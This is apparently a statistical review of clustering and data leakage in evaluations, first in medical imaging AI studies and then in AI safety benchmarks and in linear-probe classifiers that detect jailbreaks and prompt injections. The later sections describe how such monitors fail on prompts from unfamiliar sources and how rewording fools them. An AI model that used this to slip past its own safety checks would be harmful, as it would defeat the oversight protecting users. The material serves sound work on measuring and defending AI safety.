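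Soares, Botan and Kessler (2026), in *Contrast-enhanced ultrasound versus CT angiography for endoleak detection after EVAR*, pooled 18 studies of two ways to find leaks around a stent graft in the aorta. Seven of the studies, which contributed 968 of the 2,452 paired examinations (39.5%), had a moderate or high risk of clustering because some patients had repeat examinations. Soares and colleagues had no patient-level data, so they treated all the examinations as independent and warned that this overstates precision.

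The problem is less serious than the figure of 39.5% suggests. The seven studies had about 580 patients, with an average of 1.7 examinations per patient. If patients had similar numbers of examinations, the true standard error would be at most 1.3 times the naive one, even if repeat examinations always gave the same result. When Soares and colleagues left the seven studies out, pooled sensitivity rose from 0.909 to 0.925 and specificity fell from 0.944 to 0.920. This is consistent with clustering affecting precision without systematically raising or lowering accuracy, although the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

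Sometimes researchers can't fix the problem. In *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer*, a comparison of endoscopic imaging methods, the dataset had no record of which images came from which patient, so the researchers computed intervals as if the images were independent and said so. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* notes that many studies treated several teeth or images from one person as independent, but doesn't give a number.

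### Studies that may have split by image

Counts of bad splits are even less certain, because a paper that split by image may not mention it. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed splitting by patient. The reviewers call image-level splitting the most common flaw. Some of the other 12 publications didn't state the level, so at most 12 of the 16 split by image.

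Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues (2026), in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, reviewed 278 studies. About 31% of them represented scans as slices or small patches, which makes leakage easy. Few of the studies that fed slices or patches to convolutional networks reported keeping each person's images together. The share of studies with leakage could be lower than 31%, because some may have split by person without saying so, or higher, because repeat scans of one person and segments of a brain recording can leak in the same way.

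The reported results don't show how often studies used the wrong unit either. Among studies that distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, about 41% reported an accuracy above 95%. The random-label experiment by Yagis and colleagues showed that an accuracy this high means little unless the paper states how the data were split. But distinguishing these two groups is one of the easier tasks in the field, so some of the high scores may be genuine.

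*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reported a much better result, rating 85 of 91 studies (93%) as having a low risk of leakage. Almost all of them described their splits explicitly. Some of the difference from the dental review may be real, because a network that takes one whole scan per person has no slices to divide between training and test sets. But the dental review counted confirmed patient-level splits, while the neuroimaging review judged the overall risk from each paper's description, so the rates of 25% and 93% can't be averaged into a figure for medical imaging as a whole.

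### How imprecision becomes inflation

When researchers try several models and report the best, a margin of error that is too small can hide how much of that model's score is due to luck.

Suppose a team tests ten models on the same patients. All ten have a true AUROC of 0.80, so none is better than the others. The true standard error is 0.045, as in the earlier example of copied images. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors above the true value on average. The expected score of the winner is

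0.80 + 1.54 × 0.045 = 0.87

An analyst who counts copied images as independent wrongly puts the standard error at 0.014. From that figure, the analyst expects luck to raise the best score only to 0.82 and attributes the remaining 0.05 to skill.

The confidence interval appears to support this conclusion, because with the naive standard error it runs from 0.84 to 0.90 around a score of 0.87 and excludes the true value of 0.80. If the team repeated the whole contest many times, an interval this narrow would contain the winner's true AUROC only about 4% of the time. The correct standard error would raise that to 78%, which is still short of 95% because the team chose the model for its high score and the interval is centred on that score.

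In practice the errors are correlated, because all the models face the same patients. We can divide each model's error into a part that all the models share, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − ρ. The shared part doesn't affect which model wins, and it averages out to zero over many test sets. Only the separate parts contribute to the inflation:

Expected inflation = 1.54 × 0.045 × √(1 − ρ)

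A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, so the winner's expected score is about 0.835 instead of 0.87. Correlations this high are realistic, since the standard errors for Obuchowski's two angiography readers imply a correlation of about 0.80 between their errors. Errors might be even more similar between near-copies of one network, and less similar between models that use different kinds of information.

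The inflation also depends on how many models the team tries. This table shows the expected best score when all of them have a true AUROC of 0.80:

| Models tried | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 | Expected by an analyst who assumes independent errors of 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 0.869 | 0.835 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 0.913 | 0.856 | 0.835 |

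With ten models and a true correlation of 0.75, the analyst's two mistakes partly cancel. Assuming independence overstates the effect of luck, but using the naive standard error understates it by more. An analyst who used the correct correlation but kept the naive standard error would expect a best score of only 0.811.

Real models usually do differ in quality, which makes luck less important but doesn't remove it. Suppose the true AUROCs of the ten models vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the errors are independent again. The winner would score 0.883 on average, but its true AUROC would average only 0.826. Luck's share of the winner's lead over 0.80 is the error variance divided by the total variance:

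0.045² / (0.045² + 0.03²) = 69%

With 0.014 as the standard error, and the same spread of scores, the analyst would put luck's share at 7%.

More images of the same patients would do little to reduce this inflation. Choosing the model on one set of patients and scoring it once on another would work better. The expected score would then equal the chosen model's true AUROC, no matter how many models the team tried. A standard error of 0.045 would still leave a wide confidence interval.

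Menezes and colleagues found that only 11 of the 278 Alzheimer's studies they reviewed used nested cross-validation, which separates the data for choosing a model from the data for scoring it. Only about 4% tested a model on an independent group of people. Other studies may have protected themselves with a separate test set that they used once, so we can't tell from these figures how many chose a model by its test score. Still, Menezes and colleagues describe highlighting the best configuration as common practice. Nearly a quarter of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, few enough that luck could substantially raise the best score.

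Selection can also happen across a whole field. ADNI, one of the Alzheimer's collections that Yagis and colleagues used, supplied data for 160 of the 278 studies. Even if each team tests only one model, the highest published score is the best of many results from overlapping groups of people. Selection can also happen among measurements. In the retinal studies reviewed by Caplash and colleagues, researchers often compared several measurements between patients and healthy people. Of the 99 studies where a correction for multiple comparisons was relevant, 62 lacked one.

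### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Current guidelines are clearer about splitting than about the margin of error. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated a widely used list, which now has 44 items. Under item 20, researchers should report the level at which the training and test sets are separate, which should generally be the patient or higher. The level should also appear in the abstract. Under item 26, researchers should explain how they chose the final model from all those they trained, which would help readers judge the inflation from selection.

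CLAIM also recommends reporting confidence intervals, using the bootstrap when researchers can't calculate them directly. But it doesn't specify whether to resample patients or images, and no item includes an adjustment for clustering. A study could therefore split its data correctly and satisfy the checklist, yet report an interval that is far too narrow. The sample-size item recommends calculating how many cases a test set needs for a given AUROC and interval width, but omits that this number must be multiplied by the design effect when there are several images per patient.

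TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Its glossary, in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), defines evaluation data as sharing no participants with the training data. Clustered data have their own 19-item checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster. The examples in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* are patients grouped by study, practice or hospital, which is one level above images grouped by patient.

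The newest of the three is STARD-AI, a guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies that Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues published in 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, STARD-AI overlaps heavily with CLAIM on how researchers divide their data.

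Most evidence on adherence concerns CLAIM. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combined assessments of 421 studies against the 2020 version and found that the median study reported 68% of applicable items. Fewer than half reported measures of statistical uncertainty, the precision of their accuracy estimates or the reason for their sample size.

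The assessors marked the item on the level of splitting "not applicable" in at least half of the papers. This is odd, because any study with separate training and test sets has to split its data at some level. The mark also raises a paper's score, because it removes the item from the total.

Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, found better reporting of splits in 325 studies. On average, the studies met 87% of the requirements on dividing the data, but only 4% explained how they had chosen the size of the test set. The 87% measures reporting, not whether the studies split by patient. A paper that describes a split by image has still reported its level of splitting, and its readers know to distrust the AUROC. The dental X-ray review advises editors and peer reviewers to treat it as a red flag when a paper doesn't state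 the level.

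## Safety benchmarks whose items share a template or scenario

A safety benchmark scores a finished language model, usually with a rate such as the share of harmful requests the model carried out. Correlation between prompts does not bias that rate, but it affects the margin of error and therefore any claim that one model is safer than another or safe enough to release.

Writing good test prompts by hand is slow, so developers often write a few hundred and derive the rest from them. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, plus 8,800 prompts made by rewording every request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, translations and simple ciphers. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) includes 110 harmful tasks for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and web search. Each task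 has four versions, detailed or open-ended and with or without a hint about which tool to use first. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) starts from 157 records of agents at work and changes one feature at a time, such as how many people an action affects.

| Benchmark | Test items | Base requests or scenarios | Items per base, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 9,240 | 440 | 21 |
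| AgentHarm | 440 | 110 | 4 |
| AURA-Eval | 1,249 | 157 | 8 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that many tasks let them measure finer differences between models. For that purpose, the effective number of AgentHarm tasks is between 110 and 440, depending on how often a model treats the four versions of each base task alike.

Some recent safety evaluations account for this correlation. Shang and colleagues compute intervals by resampling whole seed records with all their variants. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend against social engineering, resamples whole families of scenarios, of which it has 20. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual test, resamples harmful behaviours. AI developers' own disclosures seem less likely to account for correlation. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations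 Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found none that reported how strongly the results were correlated.

Allowing for clusters doesn't always change the conclusion. Shang and colleagues found that all 20 models acted unsafely more often when a scenario offered no safe way to do what the user asked. For the leading models, the rates were 27% to 40%, compared with 5% to 7% when a safe way existed. The intervals for this difference excluded zero for every model, even after allowing for clusters.

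### The clustered standard error

For a simple rate, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives this formula:

Clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

SE is the naive standard error, *n* the number of prompts, *sᵢ* the score of prompt *i* (say 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise) and *s̄* the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same cluster. If two prompts from one template both fail or both pass, the product of their differences from the average is positive, which increases the standard error. Adding up the differences within each cluster, squaring each total, summing the squares, taking the square root and dividing by *n* gives nearly the same result. Obuchowski's method for the AUROC follows the same logic.

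Suppose a benchmark has 20 templates with 50 prompts each, and a model fails on 50 of the 1,000 prompts (5%). The naive standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. With an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the true standard error is 2.7 points and the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. The 95% interval, computed on the logit scale, widens from 3.8%–6.5% to 1.7%–14%.

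An ICC of about 0.3 would arise if two templates produced 20 failures each, ten templates produced one each and the other eight produced none. The average template has 2.5 failures, so the squared differences add up to

2 × 17.5² + 10 × 1.5² + 8 × 2.5² = 685

Dividing the square root of 685 by 1,000 gives 2.6 percentage points, or 2.7 with the usual correction for having only 20 clusters. Nearly all of the 685 comes from the two bad templates. If the benchmark's developers had happened to leave those two out, the failure rate would have been about 1%.

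*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also measured the ratio of the clustered to the naive standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions on each reading passage, and MGSM has each maths problem in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio gives the effective sample size:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ratio | Effective sample size | Implied ICC |
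|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample size. Its clusters are larger (16 questions on average, compared with about three), and questions on the same passage seem to be more alike. The last column assumes clusters of equal size, so it overstates the ICC if some passages have many more questions than others.

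Questions generated from the same rule can be even more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, the average ICC was 0.90, so the whole test gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. At an accuracy of 75%, the margin of error was 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions were treated as independent.

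### How alike are safety prompts from one scenario?

DROP, MGSM, RACE-H and DiagnosticIQ all measure capability. A model might treat variants of a harmful request more alike than variants of a maths problem, because it recognises the topic and refuses, or less alike, because a change of wording can get past its safety training. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) proposes ways to measure how often a model rejects one wording of a prompt but accepts another with the same intent.

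Few safety evaluations report an ICC. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of whether models that process images give in to pressure, tested each item under five kinds of pressure. The ICC within items was 0.45 for the models' reasoning and 0.46 for their answers. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of whether models' advice misses the goal, reports a between-scenario variance of 1.72, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.34. Each cluster contains different models' responses to one scenario, so this ICC reflects how much scenarios differ in difficulty for models in general.

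The design effect should be calculated with the ICC of the observed passes and fails, not with these ICCs, which come from logistic regressions. Such regressions assume that a hidden continuous score lies behind each pass or fail. The noise in that score has a fixed variance of 3.29, so their ICC is the variance between items divided by the sum of that variance and 3.29. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, warns that the ICC of the observed passes and fails is smaller. If the hidden scores vary normally between items, an ICC of 0.45 on the hidden scale becomes about 0.33 when a model fails half the time and about 0.16 when it fails 5% of the time.

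The ICC of 0.3 in the template example may therefore be somewhat high for a model that rarely fails. With an ICC of 0.16, the standard error would be about 2 points instead of 2.7, still three times the naive one. In simulations with clusters of 8 to 24 questions, Mandujano Reyes found that this ratio averaged between 1.4 and 2.1.

Even a tiny ICC matters if the clusters are large enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, into 14 subjects with about 859 questions each, so an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of 9.6. After allowing for clustering by subject, the test could no longer resolve the difference in three of nine comparisons between models with neighbouring ranks. When the questions were grouped by similar difficulty instead, it could resolve none of the nine. The ICC estimates are also uncertain with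 only 14 clusters.

Some benchmarks don't label which prompts belong to the same cluster. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) looked for clusters in the text of the prompts. They used a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, grouped prompts with similar numbers, and used the test results to help determine the number of groups. In four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

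That factor is the number of prompts divided by the number of groups, so it assumes all prompts in a group have the same chance of success. If their chances differ, the loss of information is smaller. Prompts with similar wording can also produce different results, just as similar images of one patient can get very different scores.

### No failures in 1,000 prompts

Safety teams often hope to see no failures, but if a model passes all 1,000 prompts, the naive formula, the clustered formula and the cluster bootstrap all give a margin of error of zero. The same problem arises when a classifier ranks every pair correctly.

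The usual remedy is to find the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. For *n* independent prompts, this rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, so 1,000 independent prompts with no failures give a 95% upper bound of 0.3%. Kaur applies this calculation to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and gets 0.57%, or one failure in 174.

If all 50 prompts in a template behave alike, the 1,000 prompts amount to 20 independent observations. With no failures observed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If one template in seven were unsafe, a sample of 20 templates would include no unsafe ones about 5% of the time.

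Most benchmarks fall between these extremes. A beta-binomial model can cover them by giving each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose spread depends on the ICC. A simpler shortcut is to put the effective sample size into the formula for independent prompts. Kaur advises against the shortcut, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect is only an approximation based on variances. For the 20 templates, the two methods give:

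| ICC | Upper bound, beta-binomial | Upper bound, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |

The shortcut is about twice as pessimistic in the middle rows because it doesn't account for the many chances a weak template has to fail across 50 prompts. A template that fails on one prompt in ten would pass all 50 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result rules out many such templates even though their prompts are correlated.

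But the bound depends heavily on the ICC, which evaluators can't estimate from a test with no failures, so they have to assume a value or take one from a similar model that does fail. A report of "no failures in 1,000 prompts" could support an upper bound of 0.3% or 14%, and readers can't tell which without knowing how many templates there were and how alike their prompts are.

### When there are only a few templates

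Like Obuchowski's formula, the clustered standard error needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. *Beyond Detection*, with 20 families, and the example with 20 templates are both well below that.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested the formula on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions in which some clusters were harder than others. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. When data were scarce, the clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely. Small sample size was part of the problem, since even with 100 independent questions the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Of the methods tested, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters was accurate at every sample size.

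The Bayesian method is also based on the beta-binomial model, but it doesn't require a fixed ICC. It works as follows:

1. Draw many pairs of values at random, each consisting of an overall failure rate and a number *d* that says how similar the templates are. The ICC is 1 / (1 + *d*), so a large *d* means that all templates have nearly the same failure rate.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed number of failures in every template would be.
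3. Resample the pairs in proportion to these probabilities. The middle 95% of the resampled failure rates is the interval.

The distributions in the first step are priors, which express what the analyst believes before seeing the data. All failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely, and *d* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The prior on *d* implies that the analyst expects strong clustering, since it gives the ICC a median of 0.59 and only a 10% chance of being below 0.3.

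The data would largely override that expectation if there were plenty of failures, but they can't when there are none. For 20 templates of 50 prompts each with no failures, these priors put the 95% upper bound at about 8%, compared with 1.9% if the ICC is known to be 0.3. An analyst who has evidence of weaker clustering can justify a different prior but should state it, because the choice changes the bound by a factor of four.

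The simulations also favoured the Bayesian method, since they generated the data from the same priors that the method assumed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* checked this by simulating models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the CLT ones.

At least one safety exercise has used a model of this type. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and fitted a beta-binomial model that grouped tasks by benchmark. Adding another level that grouped benchmarks by domain made the fit slightly worse.

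### Several answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so evaluators often send the same prompt several times. The answers to one prompt then form a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends averaging the scores for each prompt and computing the standard error from those averages. Treating all the answers as independent gives the wrong standard error.

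Repeating prompts improves precision, but only to a limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the example of a test on which the model's chance of success is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers to one prompt is 1/6, so the ICC is 1/3. By the design effect formula, *K* answers to one prompt give as much precision as 3*K* / (*K* + 2) independent prompts. This equals 1.5 for two answers and 2 for four, and it stays below 3 however many answers are sampled.

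*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name, found a similar correlation. It collected 20 answers to each prompt, as a safety test might, though it isn't one itself. The ICC was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

Repeated answers can also make it unclear what a rate measures. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 answers, and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Those four cases are prompts, so the failure rate is 4 / 328, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

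Users receive answers, though, and the share of harmful answers is a different quantity. If each of the four prompts had one to five harmful answers, that share was between 4 / 1,640 and 20 / 1,640, or 0.2% to 1.2%. The card doesn't include enough information to narrow this range.

The same problem arises with grading. Safety evaluators commonly use a language model to judge answers, and may have it judge each one several times to reduce noise. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times and found ICCs from 0.50 to 0.93 on its main dataset. Ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again.

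A judge can also be wrong in the same direction on many items, and resampling its verdicts will not reveal the error. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, replacing one judge with another raised one model's measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. A difference between two ways of writing the prompts changed much less, from 11.5 points to 9.9.

Human red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, also produce clustered prompts, because they may base each prompt on the model's last answer. Kaur counts a hundred such prompts from one expert as one trial, and says a second trial would require starting again with a different person or seed. Treating the hundred prompts as independent would make a failed attack look like far stronger evidence of safety than it is.

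### Does clustering matter if the benchmark is a fixed list?

A benchmark's developers may object that its prompts are a fixed list, not a random sample. Every model gets the same prompts, and its score is a fact about its performance on them. On this view, there is no larger population of templates, and correlation between prompts is irrelevant.

The objection is correct about the score on these 1,000 prompts. If a model always gives the same answer to each prompt, its failure rate on them has no sampling error, whether or not the prompts are clustered. If its answers vary, the only uncertainty comes from that variation, and evaluators can reduce that uncertainty as far as they like by running each prompt more times.

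But the objection also rules out the naive standard error, which treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. Anyone who reports one has accepted that the result should apply beyond the list, and has to say what the larger population is and how the prompts could have come from it. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues, who similarly argue that the way researchers drew the sample determines whether they should cluster, and that correlation within groups isn't enough to decide this.

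For the model that failed on 5% of prompts, with most failures in two templates, the possible claims have very different standard errors:

| What the 5% describes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts, if the model's answers never vary | 0 |
| New prompts written for the same 20 templates | 0.6 points |
| New prompts written for new templates of the same kind | 2.7 points |

The figure in the second row is slightly below the naive 0.7 points because the developers took exactly 50 prompts from every template, so the mix of templates could not vary by chance. It would be the right figure if the 20 templates covered every type of attack the team cares about. The naive figure would be right if each prompt came from its own randomly chosen template, but the developers did not build the benchmark that way.

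The same reasoning can apply at several levels of one benchmark. Xie and colleagues chose the 44 topics in SORRY-Bench to cover a whole taxonomy of risks, so it makes sense to treat them as fixed. The ten requests under each topic are only examples of what a user might ask, so a claim about the whole topic has to allow that ten other requests might have given a different result.

The choice of population can matter more than the choice of formula. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined a combined score from several benchmarks, including MMLU, a knowledge test divided into subjects. MMLU accounted for 9% of the score's variance when the paper resampled single questions, but 87% when it resampled whole subjects. Both calculations used the same data, but the second estimated how the score would change with other subjects.

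Bayesian models also involve this choice, though less visibly. For one set of Garak attacks on Mamba, a small model, the naive estimate of the success rate was 0.31 (interval 0.22 to 0.40), while the method used by Llewellyn and colleagues gave 0.26 (interval 0.24 to 0.28). The estimates differ because the method weights each group of prompts equally, much as an imaging study might weight patients equally instead of images.

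The narrower interval is more surprising, because clustering should mean that the data contain less information than they seemed to. The interval is probably narrower because the method estimates the average over the groups in the benchmark and doesn't allow for the chance that other groups would behave differently. It therefore applies to the question in the second row of the table, not the third.

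A clustered standard error supports claims about new templates only if the new templates resemble those in the benchmark. *Beyond Detection* warns that its intervals describe variation across the scenario families its developers constructed and are not guarantees about real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, so it doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

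Attackers also don't pick templates at random. In the example, two of the 20 templates each make the model fail 40% of the time. Someone who discovers either one will keep using it, so the 5% average understates that person's success rate, even if evaluators compute its margin of error correctly.

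## Safety classifiers tested on prompts from familiar sources and authors

A safety classifier may have to flag harmful requests, attempts to hijack an AI agent, or lies by the model it monitors. Unlike a benchmark, it needs training data, which developers often take from the same public collections as the test prompts. Training and test prompts can then share sources, which can raise the AUROC itself. Many safety classifiers are linear probes, which are simple classifiers (usually logistic regressions) trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes from each prompt as it produces an answer.

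Probes often reach an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out prompts from their training sources. Their AUROC is usually lower on prompts from new sources, and sometimes no better than chance. The share of this difference caused by leakage is harder to determine.

### When the source determines the label

Many public prompt collections contain only harmful prompts or only benign ones. AdvBench, for example, consists of harmful requests, and the Enron corpus consists of ordinary office emails. Developers build a training set by merging several collections of each kind. According to *SoK* (2025), the largest public set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safety training) takes 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources and 1.09 million benign prompts from 14.

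Prompts from different sources differ in length, layout and vocabulary, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source. If all of a source's prompts have the same label, recognising the source is enough to get the label right. As with patients, this shortcut works on the test set after a random split, because the same sources also appear in the training set. It doesn't work on prompts from new sources, which make up most of what a deployed classifier receives.

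Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on prompts from one harmful and one benign source, using seven language models. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same two sources. On new sources of harmful requests, the probes flagged between 0% and 30.5% of those in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. One probe flagged none of HarmBench's requests but about 10% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, another new source.

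The probes seem to have relied more on the phrasing of a request than on its content. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on familiar sources, with most accuracies above 95%. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. After GPT-4o paraphrased them, the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless.

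All these figures are accuracies at one threshold. A new source could shift all the scores up or down without changing their order, which would lower the accuracy but not the AUROC. The AUROC may therefore have fallen less than the accuracy did.

### Seventeen sources, left out one at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures the effect on AUROC in the most detail. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to make a model reveal a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions to an AI agent in an email or a tool's output. For testing, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17 sources: six with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both.

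Ordinary cross-validation divides the shuffled prompts into five parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so every source appears in both the training and test data. For leave-one-source-out testing, Fomin trained 17 classifiers, each on 16 of the sources, and used each one to score the source it had not seen. The AUROCs were:

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-source-out | Gap, in points |
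|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A point here is 0.01 of AUROC. The last two AUROCs differ by 16.9 points, but the paper gives the gap as 16.5. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the Llama probe's AUROC on those was 0.997. Using an official test set doesn't prevent an inflated AUROC if the training data come from the same source.

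*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a follow-up with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, had similar results. The AUROC was 0.998 in cross-validation and 0.81 to 0.92 in leave-one-source-out testing, depending on the type of probe.

To check whether the activations reveal the source, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of features that are easier to interpret. With the raw activations behind the AUROC of 0.912, accuracy was 89.1%.

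We can calculate how high an AUROC a classifier could get from the source alone, using the number of malicious and benign prompts in each dataset. Suppose a classifier identifies every source perfectly and scores each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source: 1 for AdvBench, 0 for Enron and 0.30 for a mixed dataset called SafeGuard. Its AUROC would be 0.974, even though it can't tell a malicious prompt from a benign one in the same source. Like the identity-only test on brain recordings, this shows what recognition could achieve, and the real probe may work differently.

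The AUROC also barely measures how well a classifier separates malicious from benign prompts within a source. Only about 2% of the malicious-benign pairs contain two prompts from the same source. A classifier that guessed on those pairs and ranked all the others correctly would still score 0.99.

### Sources with both kinds of prompt

If single-class sources were the whole problem, mixed sources should show little or no gap, but several of them show a large one. This table gives accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets:

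| Source | Malicious prompts | Source in the training data | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The last two columns use different prompts from each source, so small differences mean little. In a separate cross-validated comparison, Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points over five mixed sources (range 3.4 to 22.2). That average excludes BIPIA, a collection of prompt injections that is 95% malicious. With BIPIA it is 41.1 points.

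Half of the prompts in the Jayavibhav dataset are malicious, so recognising the source can't reveal the label. The probe must have learned signs of an attack that are reliable mainly in that dataset, perhaps because of how its creators collected the two kinds of prompt. One feature more common in malicious prompts than benign ones kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left this dataset out.

Part of the loss of accuracy comes from using a threshold of 0.5 for every source, although the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. The within-source AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard among mixed sources left out of training.

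David and colleagues report a detection rate that avoids both problems. For each of seven mixed sources left out of training, they set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%. The probe caught 38.9% of the attacks, compared with 97.4% at the same false positive rate in cross-validation. The cross-validation figure covers all 29 datasets, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap, but the gap is very large.

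A classifier with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate at such a strict threshold. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), linear probes for jailbreaks had average AUROCs of 0.881 to 0.950 over 12 families of attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected only 19% to 42% of the attacks.

### How much of the gap is leakage?

An imaging researcher who splits by patient usually still trains and tests on the same disease, but leaving out a source of prompts can remove a whole kind of attack from the training data. All the password attacks come from Mosscap, for example, so the classifier that scored them was trained without any. The fall in accuracy from 99.5% to 79.4% reflects both the loss of a familiar source and a harder task.

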